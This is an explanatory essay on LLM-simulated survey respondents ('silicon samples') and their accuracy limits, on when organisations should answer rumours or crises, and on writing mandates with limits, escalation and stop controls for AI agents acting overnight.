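The supermarket with the new returns policy would need about a day to survey 400 customers. A language model told to reply as 400 different customers can produce 400 answers in minutes. Each imagined customer is a simulated respondent, and a set of them is called a silicon sample. Some companies sell these samples as a faster kind of poll, but Silver Bulletin's *ai polls are fake polls* points out that nobody has collected any new data. A silicon sample predicts what a survey would find, and the prediction may be good or bad.

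### How a silicon sample is made

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, built a simulated survey sample for Singapore from 2,012 people who had answered the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. They described each person with 14 facts, such as age, job, religion and the language spoken at home. In the prompt, they told OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that the year was 2020, that a researcher had come to visit, and that it should answer as the person described. They then gave it the questions with numbered options. Because the model's answers vary between attempts, they surveyed each simulated person 30 times, producing 60,360 sets of answers.

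A company without a survey to base its personas on can draw them from census tables and weight the answers afterwards. Suppose half of its personas are over 60, but only 30% of the town's adults are. If 70% of the older personas and 40% of the younger ones like a plan, weighting by the town's age mix lowers average support from 55% to 49% (0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40).

Some personas contain much more information. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) gave each of 1,271 simulated respondents one real person's answers from the previous year's survey. The New York start-up Aaru feeds its personas the news such people would probably read, and its British competitor Electric Twin adds its clients' customer data.

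Personas may not be necessary. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) used a small OpenAI model to predict how 20 demographic groups would answer 84 policy questions. In one version, the model answered each question 20 times as a member of the group. In the other, it estimated in a single request what percentage of the group would choose each option. The single-request estimates were closer to the real survey results in 77% of cases and cost much less.

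### Days against minutes

Texas Politics Project's *Texas 2026 U.S. Senate Poll Tracker* (2026) lists polls of the Texas Senate race by the *New York Times*, Texas Southern University and YouGov, all from late October 2026. The table compares the time those polls took with the time for one run of the Singapore sample.

| Sample | Respondents | Time to collect answers |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena | 1,215 people | 6 days |
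| Texas Southern University | 2,000 people | 5 days |
| YouGov | 2,141 people | 4 days |
| Singapore, a few questions per request | 2,012 simulated | 11 hours, for $20 |
| Singapore, all questions in one request | 2,012 simulated | 1 hour 41 minutes, for $10 |

The simulated times assume the requests run one after another. With 20 running at once, the fastest version would finish in about five minutes. It was also at least as accurate as the slower one. A survey of real people typically costs thousands of dollars.

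As with the bot detectors, a larger sample does not correct a systematic error. Low cost makes very large samples tempting, but 60,000 simulated answers would have a margin of error of only 0.4 points either way even if they were systematically wrong. After the 2024 US election, Aaru's co-founder Cameron Fink defended its forecast as "within margin of error", a phrase that Silver Bulletin calls meaningless for a sample of AI agents.

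### Campaigns and pollsters that use them

Republican campaigns began using these tools early in the 2026 midterm cycle, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, published in April. Strategists used Aaru to build simulated electorates, ask them about candidates and predict how voters would respond to advertisements. They loaded polls and news stories into another platform, MiroFish, and asked how events such as an end to the Iran war might affect voters. Users told Axios that Aaru reproduced an area's voters well, and one strategist called EyesOver, a social listening program, "crazy accurate at predicting trends". The article gives no test results to support these customers' claims.

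Democrats were more cautious than Republicans. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Google's Gemini for tasks such as coding and data analysis. In a survey of political consultants, 64% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats used AI daily, though these figures include every kind of use. The Republicans' Senate committee used AI to make advertisements, analyse data and find small donors, and one operative expected AI agents to phone voters to persuade them.

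In *It's kind of like magic*, published in the New Statesman in May, Key (2026) reported that the research company Prime Radiant was building a tool for a mayoral campaign in Britain that would suggest topics to canvassers street by street. YouGov had bought a synthetic-research company, and the pollster Savanta had launched "Virtual Personas". Several people who worked on the newest polling methods were still wary. James He, whose company Artificial Societies sells AI personas to businesses, had reservations about using them in political campaigns and thought politicians should talk to real people.

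Simulated results have also reached the public as if they were polls. In March 2026, Axios reported that most people trust their own doctors and nurses, without at first disclosing that the respondents were Aaru's AI agents.

### How well the answers match

Simulated respondents do best on familiar questions. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a test on 57 consumer surveys in which GPT-4o reached about 90% of the highest correlation possible given the noise in human answers. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites another test in which simulations did about as well as human forecasters at predicting the results of survey experiments, where researchers show different texts to different people.

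In Singapore, the simulated averages were moderately close to the real ones, with a typical error of 0.37 standard deviations. The simulated spread of opinion was much less accurate. The questions below asked how justifiable something is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

| Item | Real average | Simulated average | Real spread (standard deviation) | Simulated spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits fraud | 2.51 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.00 |
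| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 4.20 | 2.99 | 1.96 |
| Divorce | 4.14 | 6.24 | 2.86 | 1.18 |
| Death penalty | 4.70 | 5.33 | 2.99 | 0.69 |

Real Singaporeans' answers about the death penalty covered the whole scale, while the simulated answers clustered near the middle. All 60,360 simulated answers about benefits fraud were "never". Across 27 questions, the simulated answers had less than a quarter of the spread of the real ones. This is a serious fault when looking for a small group of angry people, because if 5% of the supermarket's customers hate the new policy, a sample like this may contain none of them.

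Simulated respondents can also combine answers in ways that real people don't, which charts of single questions don't show. Suppose half of a town's voters want both lower taxes and a new hospital, and the other half want neither. A generator that draws the two answers separately will get both percentages right, but half of its simulated voters will want one without the other, which no real voter in the town does. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this problem across 100 questions at a time. For each real person, they measured the distance to the simulated respondent with the most similar answers and the distance to the most similar other real person. They then divided the 95th percentile of the distances to simulated respondents by the 95th percentile of the distances to real people. A ratio of one means that the simulated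 sample covers the population as well as a second human sample would.

| Generator | World Values Survey (US) | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| The same, with links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

All six models did worse than the crude generator in the second row, which treats a person's answers as unrelated. The comparison somewhat favors the statistical generators, because the researchers fitted them to the same people they were meant to match. Larger models and more reasoning narrowed the gap in some settings, but none beat the generator in the last row. This fault is tolerable for a campaign that needs one percentage, but it matters if the campaign is looking for people with unusual combinations of views. The pollster Natalie Jackson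 gave Silver Bulletin the example of people in Arizona and Nevada who voted for both Donald Trump and wider abortion rights in 2024.

Campaigns and marketers also want to know which group to target. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four models with a simple lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people who fit the same description. On US attitudes, the models at best tied with the table at predicting individuals' answers. On values across 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the best simple predictor. They also exaggerated the importance of identity. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the simulated variation. A team using the simulated answers to choose a target group would have picked the wrong one in 50 to 72% of cases, and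 using a more capable model did not reduce that risk.

Other tests have found the opposite error, with simulated groups differing too little. The studies used different models, questions and ways of building personas, so a buyer can't apply a standard correction to the group differences in a simulated poll. She would have to check the supplier's method against real groups' answers.

### Opinion about something that happened this morning

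Suppose a video posted at 8 a.m. shows a party leader shouting at a nurse, and her campaign wants to know by noon how many voters she has lost. The model simulating the voters finished training months ago, so their answers will be the same as yesterday's unless the prompt mentions the video. If it does, the model's output will be a guess at how each persona would react, based on older scandals and the staff's description of the video.

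Telling every persona about an event also prevents the campaign from learning how many voters have heard of it, which is one of the main things it needs to know. In the supermarket's survey, about 40% of the customers who had heard of the new returns policy disliked it, but those unhappy customers were only 5% of all customers. A silicon sample in which every persona was told about the policy would put the unhappy share at 40%, even if it predicted every informed customer's reaction perfectly.

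Few tests use fresh events, and the closest ones cover weeks or months rather than hours. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) examined near-daily predictions of the candidates' favourability from nine model configurations during the 2024 US campaign. The typical model put Kamala Harris at about 60% favourable, 10 to 15 points above the polls. Many models repeated the same figure for days, and GPT-4o never changed its figure for Trump. Web search made the answers change more often without making them more accurate. Although these models are old and were asked for national percentages without personas, the results show that a change in a model's answer does not prove that public opinion has changed.

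Newer models have now been tested on elections whose results could not have been in their training data. In *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the polling company Verasight describes a test on 14 races that used a version of GPT-6 and 1,000 personas per state. The company fixed its forecasts five weeks before election day and compared them with polling averages from the same date.

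| | Simulated | Polling average |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Verasight sells real surveys, so it had a commercial interest in this result, and 14 races are too few to be conclusive. Much of the gap comes from the average lean. Without it, the typical errors would be about 6.0 and 5.1 points. The simulation was worst for young people, independents and those who had not voted in 2024. These groups have the weakest party ties and may be the first to change their opinions when something happens.

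A test on the same year's House elections erred in the other direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave their personas biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news. The added material moved the estimates towards the Democrats, which was the right direction judging by the polls, but much too far, giving them a simulated lead of 18.7 points against 8.7 in the polling average. Two careful teams erred in opposite directions in one election season, so a campaign can't assume that simulations always favour the same party.

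*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) measured how opinion changes when people learn something, which neither election test did. It gave humans and personas the same balanced information and asked for their views before and after. The people became less hostile towards the opposing party, while GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile. A campaign that used such personas to predict the effect of the information could get even the direction wrong.

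People in the industry disagree about how much this matters. Ben Warner, co-founder of Electric Twin, argues that academics' failures don't mean a well-funded company must fail too. He showed Silver Bulletin a comparison in which his system replicated answers more accurately than a published method, but he also said that it "is not a crystal ball". Fintan Smith of Convergent Opinion, a British polling start-up, told Key that the method might work for routine market research but could miss anything novel. His example was party leaders running round Westminster in chicken costumes, for which a model would have no precedent.

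A campaign could test its own supplier by recording each simulated prediction within hours of an event and then polling real voters. After 20 events, it would know how often the predictions got the direction right. Until a supplier can show such a record, its noon figure is a guess about the video and should carry no more weight than an experienced adviser's guess.

### Correcting the simulation with real answers

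Researchers can use a small human sample to correct a large simulated one, a method called prediction-powered inference. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) describes its standard form. The researcher has a model predict everyone's answer, asks a few of the same people for their real answers, and uses the average difference to correct the overall estimate.

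Suppose the supermarket has loyalty-card records for 10,000 customers. A model predicts whether each customer accepts the new returns policy, and it predicts that 62% do. The company then surveys 200 of the 10,000, chosen at random.

| | Customer accepts | Customer objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted "accepts" | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Model predicted "objects" | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

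Among these 200, the model predicted 60% acceptance and the real figure was 50%, so it was ten points too high. The corrected estimate for all customers is 62 − 10 = 52%. Its margin of error is about 6.1 points, compared with 6.9 for the 200 real answers alone. The 10,000 predictions therefore reduced the margin of error as much as about 57 extra interviews would have.

That is a modest gain from a model that was right for 80% of customers. If it had been right for only 60% and just as biased, the margin would have grown to 8.7 points, worse than ignoring the model, unless the analyst gave its predictions less weight. In Singapore, simulated respondents gave the same answer as their real counterparts only about 40% of the time, though many of those questions had ten options. The method also takes as long as the human survey does, so it can make a one-day survey somewhat more precise but can't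 produce a valid answer sooner.

Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton was talking about methods that increase the power of a real survey when he told Key that combining real and simulated respondents is "kind of like magic". Simply adding simulated people to a poll is different, because their answers can skew the result. The Public Sentiment Institute "boosted" 373 real respondents with 114 AI agents. If 50% of the real people and 70% of the agents had supported a policy, the combined sample would have shown 55% support, with a smaller stated margin of error than the real respondents alone would have given.

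When there is no time to ask anyone, Tan and Zrnic propose using the model's past errors to estimate how far off a new result might be. Suppose the supermarket has 19 old questions with both real and simulated results, and the second-largest gap between the two was 12 points. If the new question is like the old ones, there is a 90% chance that its gap is no larger. A simulated result of 62%, give or take one point, then becomes a range from 49 to 75%. The range is wide, but it reflects what the company knows in the first hour. The guarantee weakens as the new question becomes less like the old ones, so it is weakest for an event without precedent.

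Partial pooling, an ordinary statistical method, is an alternative to simulation. It improves the estimate for a small group by moving it towards the results for other groups. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026), a preregistered comparison on Korean survey data, found that partial pooling beat synthetic respondents when they were used as estimators, but not when they were used as covariates. A company with a few real answers from each group should try partial pooling before it pays for simulated customers.

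### Screening a message and claiming consent

The philosopher of technology Claudio Novelli and his colleagues at Yale have drawn up rules for how political parties use simulated focus groups, as he explained to Karpas (2026) in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*. Under these rules, parties should not use the simulations to learn how people make sense of politics. They may use them to help choose what to do if the decision is minor and reversible and the simulation is good enough. For example, parties may use them for internal brainstorming but not for deciding whether to join an alliance.

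Screening messages fits these rules well. Suppose a party has 40 draft slogans and can afford to test five on real voters. If it picks five at random, it has a one-in-eight chance of including the best. A simulation that put the best slogan in its top five half the time would quadruple that chance. When it missed, the party would only end up with a somewhat weaker slogan, and real voters would still judge the final five. Since simulations predict the results of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters, they may screen slogans no worse than the party's staff, and they can do it overnight.

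Defenders see wider benefits. Gong and colleagues argue that cheap simulated polls could help candidates and local governments that can't afford real ones. Ministers could also test a tax idea on simulated respondents without first leaking it to the newspapers, as businesses already test product ideas. Even so, Jon Nash, co-founder of Prime Radiant, told Key that there was "very little appetite for anything synthetic" in policy work, because it lacks credibility.

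When a minister tells parliament that 60% of the public accept a new tax, she is claiming public consent, which implies that people were asked. Those who object can challenge how they were asked. If the figure came from a model, no member of the public had a chance to object, even if the figure is accurate. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, worries that leaders will take their idea of public opinion from AI and repeat it to the public, who may then adopt it. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that replacing human answers entirely could disconnect opinion research from the people it is meant to describe. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) points out the risk of deliberate misuse, because a campaign can test manipulative messages on simulated voters as cheaply as honest ones.

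The supermarket could reasonably use simulated customers tonight to choose between three ways of explaining its returns policy. But it has to ask real customers before it tells a newspaper that most of them are happy with 28 days.

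## Deciding whether to answer now, later or not at all

The supermarket can explain its returns policy tonight or wait a day for its survey. An organisation should keep waiting as long as it expects to prevent more harm by avoiding mistakes than it causes by delaying.

Suppose a software company sees a rumour that hackers have stolen its customers' passwords. Until it responds, worried customers cancel, which costs it $50,000 an hour. A wrong answer, such as denying a real theft, would cost $2 million. An immediate answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, and four hours of checking would cut that to 15%. Checking would save an average of $300,000 (15% of $2 million) and cost $200,000 in cancellations, so it is worthwhile. If customers cancelled twice as fast, checking would cost $400,000, and the company would do better to answer at once. Checking breaks even when cancellations cost $75,000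 an hour.

The company can also stop checking earlier. The first hour usually settles more than the fourth, so the chance of error might fall like this:

| Wait | Chance of error | Expected cost of errors | Total if delay costs $50,000 an hour | Total if delay costs $100,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | $600,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| 1 hour | 24% | $480,000 | $530,000 | $580,000 |
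| 2 hours | 20% | $400,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| 3 hours | 17% | $340,000 | $490,000 | $640,000 |
| 4 hours | 15% | $300,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 |

If waiting costs the company $50,000 an hour, it should answer after three hours, because a fourth hour of checking would save only $40,000. Even at $100,000 an hour, it should spend one hour checking before it answers.

Looking only one hour ahead can mislead, though. If the answer depends on a log that no engineer can open until the fourth hour, the first three hours of waiting bring no benefit, so the company has to compare answering immediately with waiting until the log is available. Waiting also doesn't help if nobody can name a fact that might arrive and change the answer.

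Few executives could say whether their chance of error is 30% or 40%, but they can work out how much waiting would have to reduce it. When each hour of delay costs $50,000, waiting four hours is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a $2 million mistake by at least ten percentage points. An engineer may well know whether the log would do that.

When delay is harmful, a crude way of choosing can be good enough. *When time is money* used computer simulations to compare decision strategies when each moment of thought carried a penalty. One very simple strategy that did well was to choose the option that is best on the most important point, and consider the next point only to break a tie. In two experiments, people generally adapted to the penalty for delay, though they sometimes failed to.

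### A small step that can be undone

Before it has a full answer, the software company can post that it is checking the claim and let customers lock their accounts with one click. Suppose this costs $20,000 in support calls and cuts cancellation losses from $100,000 to $25,000 an hour. Waiting four hours then costs $120,000, including the support calls, and still reduces the expected cost of errors by $300,000. The total expected cost is $420,000, compared with $600,000 for a full answer at once and $580,000 for the best silent wait.

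The step works because it protects customers whether or not the rumour is true, and the company can remove the lock in the morning. If the step didn't slow the cancellations, it would only add $20,000 to the bill.

A decision is reversible if the company can undo it with little effort or damage compared with what is at stake. Before acting, the manager can write down who would undo the step, how long that would take and what damage would remain. A price change usually passes this test, but a public denial doesn't. Other steps can be formally reversed while the damage continues. Cracker Barrel restored its old logo after eight days, but its traffic stayed weak for weeks.

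### Companies that decide fast

Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, studied eight microcomputer companies and found that those that decided faster considered more, contrary to what executives often assume. Her team interviewed every member of each company's top management in 1984 and 1985 and reconstructed one or two major decisions at each, such as whether to develop a new product. Four companies took six weeks to four months over each decision, and the other four took six to 18 months.

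The fast teams used more information, but it was about the present. They tracked bookings, cash, stock and competitors' moves daily or weekly, whereas one slow team spent about six months forecasting technical trends. The fast teams also weighed several options at once. A company that Eisenhardt calls Zap needed cash, so it pursued an alliance, a share offering, bank loans and venture capital together. When its preferred partner withdrew, it quickly signed with its second choice. The whole decision took three months. One of the slow companies explored a single product for nine months and, when that fell through, spent another five looking for an alternative.

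Another fast team planned for the worst outcome of each major decision, which one vice president called "knowing your way out of each decision". Slow teams weren't always careful. After nearly a year on one product idea, the chief executive of a slow company suddenly chose another that nobody had seriously analysed.

The fast companies went on to do better. Sales at one rose by 500%, while one slow company went bankrupt and another lost 30% of its sales. But Eisenhardt calls the evidence on performance "tenuous". In her figures, sales were already rising in 1984 at all four fast companies and were flat or falling at the four slow ones, so growth may have given the fast teams the confidence to decide quickly. Profit can't explain their speed, since two of the fast companies were making heavy losses.

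Judge and Miller extended this work in 1991. They found that faster teams considered many options at once in every setting they examined, but that speed went with higher performance only in fast-changing industries. In *Strategic decision speed and firm performance*, Baum and Wally (2003) used data collected from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000 and found that fast decisions predicted later growth and profit. Because the speed came first, success is less likely to have caused it, but another factor such as able managers could have caused both.

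In *Fast or Slow?*, Kolev, Dykes and colleagues (2025) pooled 127 studies and found that speed has a modest average link with company performance, 0.21 for decision speed and only 0.10 for response speed. If these are correlations, as is usual in such studies, response speed accounts for about 1% of the variation in performance between companies. A company that buys software mainly to answer rivals sooner can therefore expect little benefit from the speed alone.

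Speed can also do harm. Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast*, cite a 2005 study by Forbes in which new companies that decided fast were less likely to survive. They tried to explain such conflicting findings by examining one strategic decision at each of 117 UK firms. One executive rated the decision's speed and another rated its quality. In fast-changing markets, faster decisions were better when there was plenty of room to grow, but worse when opportunities were few and competition was fierce.

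Shepherd and colleagues argue that a firm with ample resources can correct a bad choice, while a firm in a hostile market often can't. That would make reversibility the main reason speed helps some firms and hurts others. This is plausible, but they measured market conditions rather than whether each decision could be undone, and 117 decisions is a small sample for a pattern that depends on three factors at once.

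None of these studies covers decisions made in hours. The quickest decision in Eisenhardt's sample took six weeks. Her findings still suggest that an executive can prepare by having up-to-date figures and a second option worked out before a rumour arrives.

### Breaking bad news first

If the software company confirms the theft, it can announce the news before a journalist does, which crisis researchers call stealing thunder. *Crisis response and crisis timing strategies, two sides of the same coin* reports an experiment in which an organisation that disclosed its own crisis needed to give only objective information. When someone else broke the news, the organisation also needed a response strategy, such as accepting responsibility. Early disclosure therefore protects a company's reputation and also saves time, because the company usually knows what happened before its directors and lawyers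 agree on who is to blame.

Disclosing bad news first doesn't always protect a company's reputation. *Softening the blow* (2013) found that when a company had a good reputation, it made no difference to consumers whether the company or someone else disclosed the news. In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), disclosing first worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them, so an announcement that reads like an advertisement for the company's honesty may not work. But a company has another reason to disclose a theft of passwords, because customers can protect themselves only once they know about it.

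### Correcting a rumour without spreading it

If the rumour is false, an early correction reaches more of the people who would otherwise pass it on. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) measured this on X in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. Users of X can propose a correcting note, which X displays if raters with differing views find it helpful. The researchers tracked 40,078 posts in the spring of 2023, and X displayed notes on 6,757 of them. They compared each of these with similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared.

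| Time from post to note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in all reposts | Share of reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |

The last column is the fall in all reposts divided by the fall in reposts after the note. A note that appeared on the second day still discouraged many of the people who saw it from reposting, but about nine-tenths of the sharing had already happened. Notes that took more than 47 hours to appear were associated with faster growth in views (up 13.6%) and replies (up 27%), so a very late correction may renew attention to an old post. Slaughter and colleagues warn that these comparisons by speed are associations, because posts that get a quick note may differ in other ways from posts that get a late one. Estimates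 of the overall effect also conflict. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one analysis that found notes reduced spread by 61% on average and a later one, by the same researchers, that found no effect on engagement.

A company can't count on other users to correct a rumour in time. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that the first Community Note on misleading health posts on X took a median of 10.4 hours to appear, and that raters took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. Nearly 88% of the notes never received enough ratings for a verdict. The company also shouldn't expect a correction to change what the person who started the rumour posts in future (*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, 2026), so the correction is for everyone else who reads the post.

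Another experiment seems to favour waiting, but it tested delays of moments rather than hours. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed 2,683 people 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some while reading it, some just after, and some not at all. A week later, tags shown just after reading had reduced misjudgements by 25.3%, and tags shown during reading by 8.6%. Tags shown beforehand had no consistent effect. A tag after the headline may work like the answer to a quiz question, which people remember better after guessing.

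Much of that advantage came from the true headlines. For the false ones, the difference between tags shown after reading and tags shown during reading was small enough to be due to chance. The study therefore gives a company no reason to hold back a denial until a rumour has spread.

Executives also worry that denying a rumour will spread it to people who would never have heard it. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, tested this in three experiments with 1,718 people, using claims that hardly anyone knew. Overall, people who had seen only the correction did not believe the false claims more than people who had seen nothing. A later replication, *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, had mostly the same results. When people distrusted the source, such as a city spokesperson with an interest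 in the matter, their open-ended answers showed some sign of increased belief, but their ratings did not.

Distrust mattered in a larger experiment too. Bruns, Dessart and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*, had 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland read misinformation about climate change or COVID-19. Naming the European Commission as the author of a correction made no difference on average. But among people with little trust in the EU, a correction naming the Commission reduced the false article's credibility less than an anonymous one did. The researchers measured trust after showing the corrections, which may have affected how much trust people reported. Even so, a company that many people distrust should ask an outside security firm to publish the finding.

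Ignoring a small rumour can still be right. These experiments could easily miss a tiny effect, which would matter with a large audience. If 2,000 people have seen the password rumour and 10% believe it, 200 are worried. If the company emails a denial to all 500,000 customers and only one in 200 becomes suspicious, it has worried 2,500. It would do better to reply where the 2,000 are talking and to decide in advance what would justify a wider statement, such as a journalist's call or 20 questions to the support desk within an hour.

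### A reply in four tiers

A company can split its reply into four tiers and decide in advance who may approve each, so that it is prepared if, for example, the password rumour starts to spread at 2:30 a.m.

| Tier | Content | Who may approve it at 3 a.m. | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding statement | What the company has seen, what it is checking and when it will next post | The on-call communications manager alone, using wording that the lawyers cleared in advance | Within 30 minutes |
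| Verified facts | Only what someone has checked against a record | The duty manager and the specialist who checked it, plus the on-call lawyer if it concerns personal data or injuries | As each fact is confirmed |
| Decision | Admitting fault, paying compensation or resetting every password | The chief executive, or a named deputy with the same authority | In the morning, unless waiting costs too much |
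| Review | What the company knew, when it knew it and what it should change | Nobody, because it can wait | Within a week |

The holding statement might read: "We have seen claims that customer passwords were stolen. We are checking our systems and will post again by 5 a.m. You can lock your account in the meantime." It gives no cause and denies nothing, so the company won't have to retract it whatever the engineers find. If they have found nothing by 5 a.m., the company posts that it is still checking and says when it will post next, because missing its own deadline would start the guessing that the statement was supposed to prevent.

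The duty manager also needs authority to take small, reversible steps, such as switching on the account lock, up to a fixed cost of perhaps $50,000. Otherwise she has to wake the chief executive for permission to do something the company can undo the next morning.

The timing rule can determine whether to wake him for the decision itself. With the lock in place, waiting from 3 a.m. to 7 a.m. costs $100,000 and saves $300,000 in expected errors, so he should sleep. If the company had no such step and delay cost $100,000 an hour, the duty manager should call him within the hour. If he doesn't answer within 15 minutes, the decision passes to the deputy.

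Lawyers and communications staff often disagree about how much to disclose, a tension that *How to tell the crisis* describes as well established. The paper adds that organisations often hesitate or stay silent because they fear the social and legal consequences of what a spokesperson might say. If the two groups agree on the wording of a holding statement beforehand, they don't have to argue about it at 3 a.m. They may still disagree about whether to admit fault, which is one reason to leave that decision until the morning.

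The person who approves a statement need not be the one who delivers it. *Crisis leadership*, which combined evidence from more than 30 crises, recommends that the chief executive speak when the organisation has to revise earlier statements or when people question its integrity. A junior spokesperson can therefore post that engineers are checking, but the chief executive should admit that an earlier denial was wrong. In a ministry, the senior official on duty can take the duty manager's place. But if the rumour concerns the minister's own shares, only she can approve the facts, whatever the time.

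### Signs of answering too fast or too slowly

The weekly review is more useful if the company keeps a log of when each event happened, when it learned each relevant fact, when it replied and whether it later had to correct itself. Frequent reversals suggest haste, as do two spokespeople giving different accounts on the same day. Withdrawing a "verified" fact counts as a reversal, but removing the account lock in the morning doesn't, because the company planned to do it.

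Another warning sign is that most new decisions are repairs to recent ones. *The speed trap* (Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning, 2002) followed an internet start-up for 19 months and described how a company's emphasis on fast decisions can create a need for more of them. The start-up decided faster and faster and, according to Shepherd and colleagues, eventually went bankrupt. A single company can't show how common this is, but a manager can check for it by counting how many of last month's urgent decisions had outside causes and how many resulted from the company's own earlier choices.

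A company that never makes a mistake may be answering too slowly. In the first example, the best moment to answer was after three hours, when the chance of error was still 17%. A company that answered 20 such cases at that moment would have only a 2.4% chance of getting them all right. A company that does get 20 in a row right is therefore probably waiting too long, unless its cases are easier than it thinks.

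The log can also be used to measure slowness more directly, as the time between the last fact that affected the answer and the answer itself. If an engineer confirmed at 4 a.m. that nobody had stolen any passwords, and the company announced it at 9:30 after three people had polished the wording, those five and a half hours cost it $137,500 in cancellations without making the answer more accurate.

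## Authorising AI agents to act in advance

An organisation can avoid some of this delay by making whole decisions in advance, as the retailer did when it let its agent match any price down to £185. A written mandate sets out what an AI agent may do by itself, how far it may go and when it must ask. This gives people time to deliberate beforehand and lets the agent act on their decisions at machine speed, but they have to decide about events they can only guess at.

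### A mandate for overnight repricing

The retailer's mandate for its 200 products might read as follows.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Goal | Keep the listed products competitive overnight without selling any at a loss |
| Permitted actions | Match a listed rival's public price after two readings ten minutes apart, and restore the old price when the rival does; do nothing else |
| Limits | Keep the coffee machine between £185 and £199; give up no more than £1,000 of margin a night across all products, then restore the 8 p.m. prices |
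| Escalation rules | Message the on-call manager if a rival goes below £185; she may approve any price down to £165; if she hasn't answered in 30 minutes, go to £185 and wait |
| Expiry | 8 a.m. each day; the whole mandate lapses on 31 January unless the owner renews it |
| Log | Record both readings, the rule applied and the old and new prices, in a file the agent can't edit |
| Stop control | The manager can cut off the agent's access to the pricing system from her phone, which restores the 8 p.m. prices |
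| Owner | The sales director, by name, who answers for what the agent does |

The limit on each product keeps individual losses small, and the £1,000 cap limits the total. If the retailer sells 12 coffee machines overnight at £185 instead of £199, it gives up £168, an acceptable loss. If the agent made similar cuts to all 200 products, the retailer would lose £33,600 that night, even with every product within its limit. The cap stops the agent after about six products.

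The cap also works when nobody has foreseen the cause of a loss. Suppose a rival redesigns its website, and the retailer's software starts reading monthly instalments as full prices for 60 products. The second reading makes the same mistake, so it agrees with the first. The agent sends the manager 60 messages, but she is asleep, so after half an hour it drops all 60 products to their floor prices. At a loss of £168 per product, that would cost the retailer about £10,000, but the cap limits the loss to about £1,000.

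But a cap protects only against the kind of harm it measures. Suppose the manufacturer recalls the coffee machine at 9 p.m. because it can catch fire. The agent has already matched a rival at £185, and by morning the retailer has sold 12 dangerous machines. The agent has followed every rule and used only £168 of its allowance. Telling it to do nothing when in doubt wouldn't have helped either, since the website sells machines all night with or without an agent. The retailer needs someone, or another piece of software, to watch for recalls and take products off sale.

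Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare specifying what an AI system should do to the economist's problem of incomplete contracts. No contract can cover every contingency, so the parties need some way of handling the gaps. A mandate handles them mainly through its escalation rules, which work better when they cover anything unusual (such as sales at three times the normal rate) as well as named events.

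Expiry dates help with slower changes. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated freight market in which software negotiated prices for shippers and carriers. One negotiator, trained only on isolated bargains, beat all eight rivals as a carrier when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce and it had to compete for them, the share of its negotiations that ended in a match fell from 62% to 16%. An agent that has done well all autumn may do badly in the January sales, so the owner should renew its mandate only after checking that the market still resembles the one she wrote it for.

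### A mandate for a minister's press office

A press office has less to gain and more to lose by acting overnight, so the transport ministry's agent gets a narrower mandate.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Goal | Give journalists published facts quickly and pass every other question to the right person |
| Permitted actions | Acknowledge emails in wording the lawyers have cleared; send documents the ministry has already published; draft statements for staff but never send them |
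| Limits | Send no more than 30 emails a night; never confirm, deny, apologise or comment on a person |
| Escalation rules | Ring the duty press officer about deaths, injuries, court cases, security or the minister's own money, or if three outlets ask about the same thing within an hour; if she doesn't answer in ten minutes, ring her deputy |
| Expiry | 7 a.m. each day, and at once if the minister changes or an election begins |
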